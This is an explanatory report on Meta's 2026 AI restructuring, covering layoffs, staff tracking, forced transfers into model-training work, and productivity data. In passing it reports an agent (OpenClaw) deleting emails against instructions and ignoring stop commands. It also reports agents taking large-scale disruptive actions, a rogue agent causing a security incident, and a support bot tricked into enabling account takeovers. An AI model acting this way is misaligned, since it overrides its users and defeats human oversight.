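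Meta laid off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its headcount at the end of March, and reassigned about 7,000, or another 9%. The combined 19% matches the estimate in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* (Sinkewicz, 2026) that the overhaul would affect about 20% of employees. Reuters had reported a similar figure in March for layoffs alone, but nearly half of the people affected kept a job at Meta.

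The company also closed 6,000 open jobs. The layoffs and closures together removed 14,000 jobs, a sixth of the roughly 84,000 Meta would have had if it had filled every opening and laid nobody off.

Meta listed 75,472 employees at the end of June, but The Next Web noted that this still included about 8,000 people who were leaving under the May cut. Without them, the number is roughly 67,500. Because the laid-off staff were still in the June count, the fall of about 2,500 since March must have had other causes, such as resignations and dismissals that outnumbered new hires.

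Losses varied widely between teams. TechSpot reported that some engineering units had lost as much as 30% of their people by the end of May through transfers and layoffs combined. Gergely heard of teams that were down by 30–40% and struggled with their workload. Some of the transferred engineers went to Applied AI, where they wrote programming problems for training models. Their old teams still had to run their products with fewer people, so the transfers affected the remaining colleagues much as layoffs would have.

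Parts of Meta went through something close to the milder Project OT scenarios, losing people before anyone had shown that agents could take over the work. Under the playbook, a small team was supposed to be enough because its tools were so good, but Dalton Smith's new features for Metamate were not due until 1 June, twelve days after the layoffs.

### The cancelled second wave

On the night of 19 May, hours before the layoffs, Zuckerberg met senior executives and stopped the planning for November. Meta went ahead with the first wave the next morning. Zuckerberg then wrote to the remaining staff that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year" and that the company needed to give them more stability.

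The Next Web calls this a promise, but "expect" is weaker than that. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* also noted that "company-wide" and "this year" left room for cuts to single teams in 2026 or broader cuts in 2027. Meta also kept using small AI-assisted teams. Zuckerberg had abandoned a date for further layoffs, but it was unclear how much of the reasoning behind them he still accepted.

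It is impossible to say how many jobs Meta saved by cancelling the second wave of layoffs. According to Meta, its leaders cancelled it before they had worked out how many people would lose their jobs. The human-resources executive's projection of a quarter of the workforce would have meant about 11,500 layoffs on top of the 8,000 in May, but it was a forecast, not an agreed target. Gergely guesses that Meta planned to lay off 30–40% of the whole company.

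Meta confirmed to Reuters that Project OT existed, that it had two waves, and that the most drastic scenarios reduced some teams by up to 60%. It described the project as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priority work, such as producing training data for its models. The company said the scenarios always included the option of moving staff to other teams instead of laying them off. Outlook Business reported that Meta called the project a scenario-planning exercise that ended with thousands of employees in new priority teams. Meta added that it had not gone ahead with every scenario and that "it was never assumed we would".

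Meta's reply is partly persuasive, since large companies do model cuts that they never make, and the 7,000 transfers show that redeployment was a real option. Its statement that it never intended to cut 60% of its workforce is less useful, because Reuters had written about teams, not the whole company. "Scenario-planning" also doesn't cover everything in the documents, because by May the planners had fixed months for two waves, and Meta carried out the first on schedule. It is probably fairest to call this a plan with firm dates whose size was still undecided.

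Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind, or what Meta now plans for its workforce. Several outlets gave a reason anyway. Engadget wrote in its subheading that the AI "wasn't good enough". Politis opened its article by blaming both the technology and angry employees, but ended it by saying that Reuters could not determine the cause. Both explanations are plausible. By 19 May employees were in open revolt, internal data suggested that agents were not delivering the expected gains, and some investors were questioning the cost. But all of this was still true the next morning, when Meta laid off 8,000 people. Zuckerberg's remark about stability is the closest thing to an explanation from the time, and it suggests that the employees mattered more than the software.

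## Why were Meta's employees protesting when she left?

By the time Dalton Smith announced her departure on 17 June 2026, Meta's staff were angry about layoffs and several other decisions. Since April the company had been recording how its American employees used their computers. It had also moved thousands of people, many against their will, into a unit that produced training material for AI models, and it judged employees partly by how they used AI. Dalton Smith had no reported role in these decisions, but they were part of the same overhaul as her tools, and staff took many of their complaints to her boss, Bosworth.

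### The tracking software

The software, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on work computers and took occasional screenshots, according to Roytburg's *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (2026). It covered contingent workers as well as full-time employees in the United States but did not track their phones, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*.

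MCI ran only on apps and websites that Meta had approved, such as Gmail, Google Chat and the code editor VS Code. Metamate was also on the list, so MCI could record what people typed into the assistant that Dalton Smith's team was developing. According to an analysis published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the list included hundreds of websites, among them LinkedIn, Wikipedia and Slack.

Meta wanted the recordings because AI agents still had trouble with basic tasks in office software, such as picking the right item from a dropdown menu, using keyboard shortcuts and moving between windows. Language models learn to write from text on the internet, but hardly anyone publishes a record of how they do routine office work on a computer. In 2024, before he joined Meta, Alexandr Wang said that there was no pool of valuable agent data "just sitting around anywhere", according to Platformer.

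Companies commonly use such recordings for imitation learning, though Meta's own method may differ. Software pairs each screenshot with what the person did next, for instance a click on the "Rooms" menu while booking a meeting. The model receives the screenshot and the task and gives a probability for each possible action. Training then adjusts the model to make the person's real action more likely, by reducing this sum over all the steps:

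loss = −Σ log p(action | screen, task)

If the model gave the correct click a probability of 10%, that step adds 2.3 to the loss (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.1 at 90%. A recording rarely shows why someone did something, so somebody has to work out the task afterwards. The model learns people's detours and mistakes along with their skill.

According to Entrepreneur, the top-rated comment under the announcement was "This makes me super uncomfortable. How do we opt out?" Bosworth replied that employees could not opt out on a work laptop, and colleagues responded with crying, shocked and angry emoji. Platformer obtained screenshots of similar exchanges. When employees worried that the tool would capture health or financial details from their Gmail, Bosworth suggested not checking personal email at work. When someone asked what kind of privacy review the project had passed, he answered,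 "the usual kind?" Another employee told him that his "callousness" was concerning, according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site drawing on *New York Times* reporting.

Employees in Europe were exempt, because privacy and labour laws there prevent this sort of monitoring.

Meta's official answers were more careful than Bosworth's. The company said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would use the data only to train AI, never to assess performance. Zuckerberg told a company meeting on 30 April that no human was watching what people did on their computers, according to a recording quoted by Common Dreams.

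These assurances addressed the fear of surveillance. But many employees feared that they were helping to build their own replacements, and a promise to use the data only for training AI didn't reassure them. After the Project OT documents came out in August, Gergely wrote that those employees had been right, and that Meta's AI projects aimed to lay off as many of them as possible without reducing output. The documents don't go that far, but they show that the fear was reasonable.

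On 12 May protesters left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet-paper dispensers. *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*, a Reuters report carried by RTÉ, quotes the flyers: "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" They promoted a petition against the tracking and cited the National Labor Relations Act, the American law that protects workers who organise for better conditions. In an internal post, a software engineer, Mack Ward, wrote that it was "not too late to pump the brakes" and urged colleagues to sign the petition.

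*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 people had signed the petition by 17 June. That is about 2% of Meta's worldwide headcount at the end of March, but a larger share of the American staff whom the software recorded. Some who agreed with the petition probably hesitated to sign it a week before layoffs.

In Britain, some employees began a recruitment drive with United Tech and Allied Workers, part of the Communication Workers Union. One organiser in London changed their display name on Meta's internal platforms to "Union Rep" and told Bansal the union needed 500 members for Meta to recognise it. MCI did not record British staff, so the campaign must have drawn on wider grievances. The organiser said colleagues had long considered high pay a fair exchange for the risk of layoffs, but not for monitoring and a lack of respect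 as well.

Meta made some concessions on 2 June, allowing employees to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions, according to Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta Superintelligence Labs, announced them in a memo. He also announced changes to save battery life, after staff complained that the software was sending enough data to increase their home internet use. Kasriel said his team remained confident in the privacy protections, which had gone through "several layers of risk review".

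On 18 June, the day after Dalton Smith's announcement, Meta learned that data from the programme was open to everyone at the company. According to Outlook Business, an employee had found the flaw and filed an incident report, but the first attempt to fix it failed. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations and performance data. The flaw justified the concerns of those who had asked Bosworth about safeguards in April. Meta paused MCI on 22 June, as The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reported, and said it had no sign that any employee had improperly looked at the data.

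Meta paused the recording because of a security failure, and the software was still running while Dalton Smith was writing her farewell memo. Some later accounts, including Politis' summary of the Reuters investigation, list the pause alongside better office perks among the steps executives took after the May layoffs, which makes it sound like more of a concession than it was.

### Applied AI and its "draftees"

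Maher Saba, a vice president in Reality Labs, announced Applied AI Engineering in March and invited volunteers. In April he wrote that joining was no longer voluntary. According to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team*, he told an employee who asked about it that Meta was moving its "strongest talent" to one of its highest priorities and that "the transfers aren't optional". Engineers at Meta had traditionally chosen their own teams. Engineers transferred to Saba's unit against their will began calling themselves draftees, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*.

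Even the volunteers did not have an entirely free choice. Common Dreams, again citing the *New York Times*, reported that people who volunteered for the unit were safe from the May layoffs.

Applied AI grew to about 6,500 people, or roughly one in twelve Meta employees. Engineers were the most affected. The Next Web reports Gergely's estimate that one in five or six Meta engineers might be labelling data full time, and that core product, infrastructure and security teams had lost 30% to 50% of their engineers to this work.

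Saba wanted the unit to build tools and evaluations (tests of what a model can do) for the agents that were to take over most of Meta's product work. In practice, many of the engineers wrote puzzles and coding problems.

A coding problem for training a model consists of existing software, an instruction such as "make refunds work for gift cards", and a set of hidden tests. The model attempts the problem many times, and a program runs the tests on each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to write code like the code that passed. In this method, called reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts instead of copying examples.

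The method needs problems of the right difficulty. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the model passes with probability p, the variance of its scores is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when the model passes half the time, and zero when it always passes or always fails. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves. As the model improves, its old problems stop being useful and someone has to write harder ones. Badly written tests also do damage, because the model can learn to pass them without solving the problem.

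Meta therefore had a sound reason to want good engineers for this work. Zuckerberg told staff on 30 April that Meta's engineers were much more capable than the people companies could usually get for such tasks, and that rivals did not have thousands of engineers to spare. According to TechSpot, Meta said the unit's data helped train a model that the company released in July.

For the engineers, the new work was a demotion in all but pay. Technology companies had mostly left data labelling to contractors, who worked under close supervision and with little job security. An engineer who had looked after part of Instagram now got a list of weekly tasks and had no product to show for them. Three employees who spoke anonymously to the technology magazine WIRED in June called the work "soul-crushing", according to Futurism's *The Grunt Work Will Continue Until Morale Improves*. One of them compared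 the unit to the gulag and said, "You have zero purpose in life all of a sudden." The comparison is absurd for well-paid software engineers, and three people cannot represent 6,500, but others inside the company made the same complaint. Bansal saw an internal chat in which someone asked, "Getting drafted, can I switch with someone getting laid off instead?"

The unit's structure probably made the isolation worse. It had 50 employees for each manager, according to Fortune (2026), compared with an average of 12.1 in 2025 found by the polling firm Gallup. In June, according to a recording heard by WIRED, an employee interrupted a livestream open to thousands of staff and asked the hosts to tell an AI executive that he was "a piece of [expletive]". Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, spoke of the "insanity of this company" and compared the period to running a marathon in a hailstorm.

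Zuckerberg replied in a memo on 12 June, writing, "We've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more" (Paul and Babu, 2026, *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*). He said Meta would try to find new roles for people it had reassigned to train models, and would reduce the number of employees under each manager. He also gave a reason for the transfers that Saba had not given in April. Creating the new roles had let Meta shrink its other teams, he wrote, knowing that it "could transfer some people back" if it had cut them too much. So Meta had moved these engineers partly because it needed their skills and partly as a reserve, in case the smaller teams failed.

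Bosworth went further on 15 June, admitting that the company had done an "atrocious job" of rolling out the reorganisation, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era*, which relied on WIRED's report of the memo. He promised to cap managers at about 20 direct reports and to move people between teams less often. Saba told the draftees that they could now apply for other jobs at Meta, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'*.

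Permission to apply is weaker than a right to return, since another team has to have an opening and choose the applicant. Politis reported that some engineers did later go back to their old teams. If every manager had the maximum number of reports, the new cap on managers' teams would raise the number of managers needed for a unit of 6,500 from 130 to 325. Meta would have to restore some of the management layers it had been trying to remove, and its managers could still have many more reports than Gallup's average.

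Neither executive said the plan itself was wrong. As Tech Brew noted, Meta apologised for how it had handled and explained the change but largely stood by it.

### Targets, reviews and tokens

The pressure to use AI began before the tracking and the transfers. In November 2025 Janelle Gale told employees that their performance reviews would consider their "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). Meta would reward exceptional results achieved with AI. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reported that the policy was fully in force by February.

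Some departments also set numerical targets for AI use, which leaked in March. The Week (2026), citing *Business Insider*, reported that the group that builds Meta's creative tools had a goal for 65% of its engineers to use AI to write more than 75% of the code they submitted. A group working on machine-learning systems wanted AI to assist with 50–80% of its coding by February. Meta said it was not using metrics to track the second goal.

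The best-known measure was the token, the unit of text that a language model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Engineers learned that their token use would count in performance reviews, according to The Next Web, and some began using tokens just to raise their totals. The industry called this "tokenmaxxing". Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, worth hundreds of millions of dollars at list prices, according to the technology news site The Information.

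That is about 26 million tokens per Meta employee per day, as much text as 200 novels. The figure is less extreme than it looks because an agent typically rereads its whole prompt at every step. An agent that works through a 50,000-token prompt in 40 steps processes 2 million tokens, even if it writes only a few pages of code. Thirteen such jobs a day would reach the average. Some of Meta's usage was surely wasteful, but we can't tell how much from the total.

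Token counts measure how much work the machine does, whereas Gale's phrase, "AI-driven impact", at least referred to results. A company has good reason to reward employees for learning a new tool, but an engineer who fixes a serious fault with one well-chosen question uses hardly any tokens, while a colleague who leaves an agent running all night on a pointless task uses millions. If the colleague gets the better review, others will do the same. Gergely argued that the incentives had become so perverse that an engineer might keep their job after causing an outage with careless AI-written code but lose it for writing code by hand. That is a critic's judgment rather than a documented policy.

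Reuters reported another source of unease in April. In some Reality Labs teams, a few managers were overseeing large numbers of people with the help of AI-generated performance reports. The same employees were thus supposed to use AI more, supply material to train it, and accept its reports on their work.

Management offered less on this complaint than on the others. In his June memo, Bosworth promised optional AI coaching, which might help employees struggling with the tools. But neither his memo nor Zuckerberg's is reported to have changed the targets or the reviews.

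### How widespread the anger was

The favourable score in Meta's Pulse survey, which measures how employees feel about the company every half-year, fell from 74% to 55%. The survey is better evidence of general sentiment than petitions, leaks and internal posts, which come from the people who are angry enough to act.

The score measures general sentiment, so it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the tracking, the layoffs or the transfers. It also doesn't mean that 45% of employees opposed the AI plan, since some may have given neutral answers. But a 19-point fall in a company-wide survey is too large to attribute to a few vocal critics.

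Bosworth seems to have agreed. According to The Next Web, he told staff that morale was near the worst he had seen in 20 years and compared it with morale during the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He had reason to play the problem down, because he was running the programme that many employees blamed.

Meta also tried to improve morale. Zuckerberg promised larger budgets for team trips and events, and a company-wide hackathon in July where employees would build things together using Meta's latest models. In his memo, Bosworth also promised better-stocked office kitchens. Employees openly hated the idea of the hackathon, according to The Next Web. By then, The Next Web reported in August, some of them were answering executives' internal posts with pictures of elephants, presumably a reference to the phrase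 "the elephant in the room".

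## Were the AI tools doing the work the plan expected of them?

Zuckerberg and Bosworth apologised in June for how they had handled the reorganisation, but the plan also depended on whether the AI tools were good enough. According to Gergely, Project OT, the plan for smaller teams, assumed that AI would let those teams operate as well as before. If a team loses 60% of its members, each remaining person must produce 2.5 times as much (1 ÷ 0.4) to maintain the team's output. After a 25% cut, each must produce a third more.

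Reuters' investigation in August included four internal figures that allow a rough test. Each is a comparison with a year earlier.

| Measure | Change in a year | If the year before = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | 320 |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% | 136 |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | 140 |
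| Time employees spent resolving incidents | +70% | 170 |

*220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes the first two figures to a post Bosworth wrote in early June and the incident figures to other internal posts. Meta declined to comment on the data. Bosworth ran AI for Work and had no obvious reason to understate its results, so the gap between code and features is probably real.

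### More code than features

Dividing 136 by 320 doesn't establish that Meta's code had become less than half as useful, though some accounts come close to that conclusion. In *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* ("Meta spent a whole year proving that agents can't replace employees"), the Chinese technology writer Tina (2026) calls most of the new code noise. Cornelißen writes that whatever didn't reach users got stuck along the way.

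Neither conclusion follows, because the two figures may count different things. The first covers the platforms and infrastructure that Meta's own staff use, and the second covers improvements to products such as Instagram. Suppose weekly changes to internal systems rose from 1,000 to 3,200 in a year, while changes that users could see rose from 200 to 272. These totals don't show how many of the 2,200 extra internal changes were meant to reach users. A faster database or better tests are useful even if no user sees them, and some infrastructure work leads to new features only months later.

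The amount of work in a "change" also varies. An agent may split a job into ten small changes where an engineer would have made one. Meta's performance reviews gave staff a reason to submit more AI-written code whether or not anyone needed it.

The 36% increase is more informative by itself. If the number of people working on features stayed about the same, each produced roughly 36% more of them. A team could then lose about a quarter of its members and still release as many features as the year before (1.36 × 0.75 = 1.02). After a 60% cut, it would release only about half as many (1.36 × 0.4 = 0.54). The increase is therefore very hard to reconcile with the most drastic scenarios, but close to what a 25% cut would have needed. This calculation is generous because it attributes the whole increase to AI and leaves out the work of maintaining existing products.

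A large rise in code can produce a modest rise in features, because writing code is only part of the job. A feature might take 100 hours, with 40 to write the code and 60 to decide what to build, design it, review the code, test it and release it. If agents make the writing 3.2 times as fast, it takes 12.5 hours and the whole feature takes 72.5. Output per hour rises by 38%, close to Meta's figure. Even if agents wrote the code instantly, the other 60 hours would remain and output per hour could rise by only 67%. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

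If a feature takes 100 hours of work, with 40 spent coding and 60 spent deciding, reviewing and testing, a team that has lost 60% of its members has only 40 hours to finish it. Even if coding agents did all the coding, they or other AI tools would also have to take over at least 20 of the other 60 hours. The split is invented, and real teams vary, but the example shows why executives impressed by coding agents could overestimate how many colleagues those agents would replace. More code may also lengthen the other stages, since someone has to review it.

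### Incidents and the time they took

If the 70% increase refers to the total time staff spent on incidents, the time per incident rose by about 21% (1.70 ÷ 1.40 = 1.21). If it refers to the average time per incident, the total rose by 138% (1.40 × 1.70 = 2.38). The first reading is much more likely, because The Next Web, TechSpot and Politis all describe the figure as the time employees spent on the incidents as a group. Tina writes "as much as" 70%, which would make it an upper limit, perhaps from the worst-affected teams.

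How serious this increase was depends on how much time engineers had been spending on major incidents, which isn't public. If it was 2% of their hours, it rose to 3.4%, which a company would hardly notice. If it was 10%, it rose to 17%, and the extra time would cancel a good part of what they gained from AI.

Major incidents rose only slightly faster than features, and much more slowly than code changes. For each internal code change, Meta had fewer than half as many major incidents as a year earlier (140 ÷ 320 = 0.44). This suggests that agents weren't adding faults to Meta's systems as fast as they were writing code. It doesn't prove that AI-written code was safer, because many of the changes may have been tiny.

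The type of incident was at least as worrying as the number. Infrastructure teams noticed "reliability warning signs" in March as the volume of AI-generated code grew. An internal post in April said unchecked agents were carrying out "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". For example, an agent deleting old test files can apply a mistaken rule to thousands of folders before anyone looks, whereas an engineer with the same permissions would probably stop on reaching a folder with an unexpected name.

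An AI agent's post set off a security incident at Meta, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said that nobody had misused user data and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. According to the same article, Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, described in February how an agent called OpenClaw had deleted emails against her clear instructions and ignored her commands to stop. At Amazon, agents' code changes contributed to a 13-hour outage of one of the cloud division's tools the previous December.

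### The Instagram account takeovers

The best-known failure came in early June, when attackers used Meta's new AI customer-support bot to take over prominent Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House.

The weakness was in how the system checked identity. When someone loses access to an account, the company usually confirms that they own it by sending a code to an email address or phone number already on file, where a stranger can't normally read it. Here, attackers claimed that someone had stolen the account and asked the bot to send the code to their own email address. Entering that code proved only that they could read their own email. Gergely calls this a "zero auth" password reset, meaning one that requires no proof of identity.

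Fraudsters have long fooled human support workers with the same story, but the bot made this easier because anyone could try it at any time. A language model also can't verify from a conversation alone that someone owns an account. Companies therefore need to put the check in ordinary software outside the model, so that even if the model accepts a false claim, the account's address can't be changed without independent proof.

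Meta gave the bot the power to act before putting adequate limits on what it could do, which was also the complaint in the April post about AI tools inside the company. But the bot served the public and was not one of Dalton Smith's internal tools, and the episode provides little evidence about whether coding agents made engineers more productive.

### How much of this was due to AI?

Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Meta gave its engineers more capable agents, rewarded them for using AI, moved thousands of people between teams and laid off thousands more. Any of these changes could have increased the number of incidents. When the engineer who knows a system leaves, faults in it take longer to fix, even if AI wrote none of the code. The remaining engineers also have less time to check what the agents produce.

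The warnings from infrastructure teams came in March, before the compulsory transfers in April and the layoffs on 20 May, so neither the transfers nor those layoffs can explain the warnings. Earlier cuts might have contributed, since The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports frequent layoffs at Meta since early 2025. Bosworth's figures on code and features date from early June. If they cover a full year, nearly all of that year came before the May layoffs, so the May layoffs can't be the main reason features grew so much less than code.

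The incident figures are harder to interpret. Gergely Orosz, who writes *The Pulse*, dates the collapse of Meta's engineering culture to around April in an earlier article, *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026). In his account, engineers had until then moved fast while keeping the infrastructure stable. The transfers and layoffs could account for a large share of the rise in incidents if much of it came after April, but AI-written code is the more likely cause if it came before.

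Meta could better estimate the agents' effect on major incidents by comparing units that adopted them early with similar units that had not yet done so. Suppose that incidents rose from 50 to 75 in the first group and from 50 to 65 in the second, while both lost the same share of their staff. The agents would then account for about 10 of the 25 extra incidents in the first group, and causes common to both groups would account for the other 15. Meta could make a similar comparison for its new team structure, since some units had switched to pods before others. Such comparisons would be imperfect, because units that adopt a new method early usually differ from the rest.

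### Other companies

The music-streaming company Spotify, which did not go through Meta's reorganisation, offers a partial comparison. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI more than doubled the number of changes Spotify's engineers added to its shared code each month. As a result, Spotify reviewed its quality controls, changed how it tested and monitored software, and made faulty releases easier to reverse.

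So a surge of AI-written code can strain a company's controls even without mass transfers. Spotify responded by strengthening those controls, while Meta was moving experienced engineers off the teams that ran its systems. Spotify's figure is self-reported and, like Bosworth's 220%, counts changes, so it is weak evidence of how much more useful software the company produced.

There is also some evidence in favour of very small teams. Gergely mentions a human-resources start-up with 70 engineers where one engineer runs each project, which he says works well. He also describes experiments where Anthropic and Linear, which makes project-management software, had agents fix bugs and tidy up old code automatically. The results were better than anyone might have expected not long before, but people still had to review the code before it could be merged. By late summer, agents had therefore become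 useful for more of the job, but the need for human review still limited small teams.

### Zuckerberg's July forecast

Zuckerberg told employees at a company meeting in early July that agent development over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to the Reuters report quoted by Marneedi. He added that Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". He still expected the technology to bring more benefits within three to six months.

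By "accelerated", Zuckerberg meant that agents had not improved at the increasing speed on which Meta had based its plans. He was not saying that they had stopped improving. A company that schedules layoffs around such a forecast can be right that the technology will improve and still lose the people too early.

He sounded more confident in public. In the quarterly results that Meta (2026) published on 29 July, he said that AI was "accelerating our core business today" and that "the results are already showing". Both statements can be true, because Meta's core business is advertising. AI can get better at choosing adverts without making it easier for engineering teams to work with fewer people.

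Zuckerberg has also presented faster software development as an early return on Meta's spending. Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* points out that the company has not disclosed how much development time AI has saved, whether it has reduced the need for staff, or how Meta measures the quality and security of AI-assisted code. Some employees evidently felt they were saving time. In August, Bosworth told them to stop citing gains from AI as a reason for time off, according to The Next Web.

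Meta was also trying to improve the agents. In July, Maher Saba asked engineers across the company to write at least one code change a week with the in-house agent MetaCode and to submit corrections when it made mistakes, according to The Information. Saba said this had already improved the coding of Muse Spark 1.1, the latest version of Meta's model, and that the corrections would help train its successor. He may well be right, but a better coding model mostly speeds up coding, which was already the fastest part of the work.

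Zuckerberg's estimate of three to six months points to a date between early October 2026 and early January 2027. He did not say how he would measure the benefits, so even in January it will be hard to judge whether he was right. The clearest later evidence comes from content moderation, the work of deciding which posts break Meta's rules. In March, the company had announced that more advanced AI systems would take on more of this work.

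Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that several unnamed employees told the *Guardian* in November that the change was producing mistakes. One described "skeleton teams" that had at times lost half or two-thirds of their members, about as much as the cuts in the most drastic Project OT scenarios. When the same employee tried to raise problems with particular moderation teams, the whole team was gone. Staff said the AI struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up.

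Meta replied that in its own tests, its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people. If that means 13% fewer per decision, both sides could be right. Automated systems work much faster than people, and a system that makes over 15% more decisions than the people it replaced will make more mistakes in total (1 ÷ 0.87 = 1.15). An average can also hide poor results in less common languages. Someone whose post the AI has wrongly removed needs a person to review the decision, and by the employees' account there were far fewer people left to do that.

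## Why did she leave, and was she one of many?

No outlet has reported why Emily Dalton Smith left Meta, and neither she nor the company is known to have given a reason. By early December 2026, almost six months after she announced her departure, she did not appear to have named a new employer or spoken publicly about leaving. Any explanation therefore has to be inferred from a few dates and a few sentences she wrote, and more than one could be true.

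A public statement from Smith might not have revealed much about why she left. When Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, resigned in April 2025, she gave her departure date and wrote that it was "time to create space for others to pursue the work", according to Fortune (2025). Someone could write that when leaving for almost any reason.

### Possible reasons

She may have left for reasons unconnected with the AI programme. She had spent eleven years at Meta, and when the company gave Threads a dedicated leader in 2025, it chose someone else. She might already have been looking for another job when Bosworth put her in charge of the internal tools, and she could have received an offer in May. But people seldom take on a demanding job if they expect to leave it within weeks, and her May memo reads as if she meant to see the new features through. It would help to know when she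 first talked to another employer or decided to stop working.

An exit after two months is less remarkable than it sounds, although The Next Web wrote that "the timing is the story". Suppose 50 executives got new posts in Meta's spring reorganisation, and each had a 10% chance of leaving in any given year. The chance that a particular one would leave within two months is under 2%, but the chance that at least one of the 50 would is about 58%. Reporters would then write about the one who left.

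There is no report that Smith objected to the tracking, the transfers or the layoffs, although most of the coverage makes the unrest look like the reason she left. She announced her departure five days after Zuckerberg's memo about mistakes, which Small (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta ‘Made Mistakes’*, called a "rare mea culpa. Sort of", and two days after Bosworth's harsher one. Anyone working on AI for employees that month had a difficult audience. But she agreed to stay and help Bosworth, whom many employees blamed. Someone resigning in protest would be unlikely to do that, though someone who was worn out might. Colleagues' accounts, or a critical message from her that spring, if one exists, could show whether either was true of her.

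Her wording most directly suggests that she left because the team's job was changing. She wrote that she would help Bosworth move the team to "what's next", so by 17 June they presumably expected it to become something different. A merger or a new boss might have left no role that she wanted. But she could have written the same sentence if Bosworth had decided to rearrange the team only after she resigned. A plan for the team dated before her resignation would show that the decision came first.

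China's order to undo the Manus purchase is a weaker explanation for her departure. She promised the Manus dashboards after the order, so she knew about that problem when she did. Meta's later decision to cut Manus off from its data may have been a worse surprise. But the dashboards were one of several features, and nothing in the reporting suggests that search, coding or memory depended on Manus. The explanation would be stronger if it emerged that Meta's lawyers had stopped her team from building its own version.

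It is not public whether the new features arrived by 1 June, and her departure could be explained either way. If they were late, they were 16 days late when she announced her exit, which is common for software and a poor reason to push out someone so new to the job. If they were on time, she may have chosen to leave once the work was done. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar case later that year, in which Tulloch delayed leaving until the company had launched its Muse models and assistant. Metamate's release history would show whether her team met the date, but not how much the date mattered to her.

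Perhaps the best guess is that she left because the team's remit changed, since that is the only explanation with any support in her own words. But that support is only two words long, and she is nearly as likely to have left for a private reason that the reporting doesn't hint at.

### Other departures and hires

The Next Web also described her exit as part of "a year of churn" at Meta, citing the 8,000 layoffs in May as an example. That figure doesn't measure how many people chose to leave. Several well-known people did choose to leave in 2026, but their jobs had little in common with hers.

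The closest departure in time was that of Ha Thai, who led communications for Reality Labs and also supported Bosworth. Axios' *Ha Thai departs Meta to lead comms for OpenAI devices* (2026) appeared the day after Dalton Smith's announcement, so two people who worked with Bosworth had announced their exits within about a day. Thai's new job is a simpler explanation for her move than a connection between the two exits. She had handled communications for consumer hardware for nearly two decades, including headsets and smart glasses at Meta, and OpenAI offered her a vice president's job doing the same for its new devices.

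Joel Kaplan, Meta's global policy chief and a former adviser to President George W. Bush, will leave in 2027. Meta confirmed this in October, according to Law360's *Meta Policy Chief To Leave After 15 Years*. In June, the company had declined to say whether Dalton Smith was leaving. *Joel Kaplan leaves Meta* (Newton, 2026) describes Kaplan as a longtime voice for Republicans inside the company who played a leading role in pushing it to the right. He worked on politics and regulation, so his exit reveals almost nothing about the internal AI tools.

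Researchers who build models, such as Tulloch, are a different case, because a handful of companies compete for them and they change employers often. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led Meta's work on generative AI, went to Airbnb in January, before the compulsory transfers and the May layoffs, so neither can have caused his departure. Meta also recruits from its competitors, and in August Luke Metz left OpenAI to join Meta Superintelligence Labs (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Metz had returned to OpenAI earlier that year after working at the start-up Thinking Machines.

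Meta was also hiring security experts. Eight days after Dalton Smith's announcement, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* that three founders of Virtue AI, a security start-up, were joining to stress-test Meta's AI and improve its safety protocols. These hires show that Meta could still attract specialists during the unrest, but they did not replace her, since model researchers and security experts are not obvious choices to run a product team for office software.

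We can't tell from a list of names whether people were leaving Meta faster than usual. Suppose the company has 300 people prominent enough for the press to report their exits, and 10% of them leave in a normal year. Between June and October, we would expect 12 or 13 to leave (300 × 0.10 × 5/12 = 12.5). That number would often vary by three or four by chance, so it would take about 20 exits to suggest that something had changed. Dalton Smith, Thai, Tulloch and Kaplan are only four, and a fuller list would include more people. But reporters also look harder for departures when a company is in trouble, which makes the list longer even if the rate stays the same.

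### The "resignation wave"

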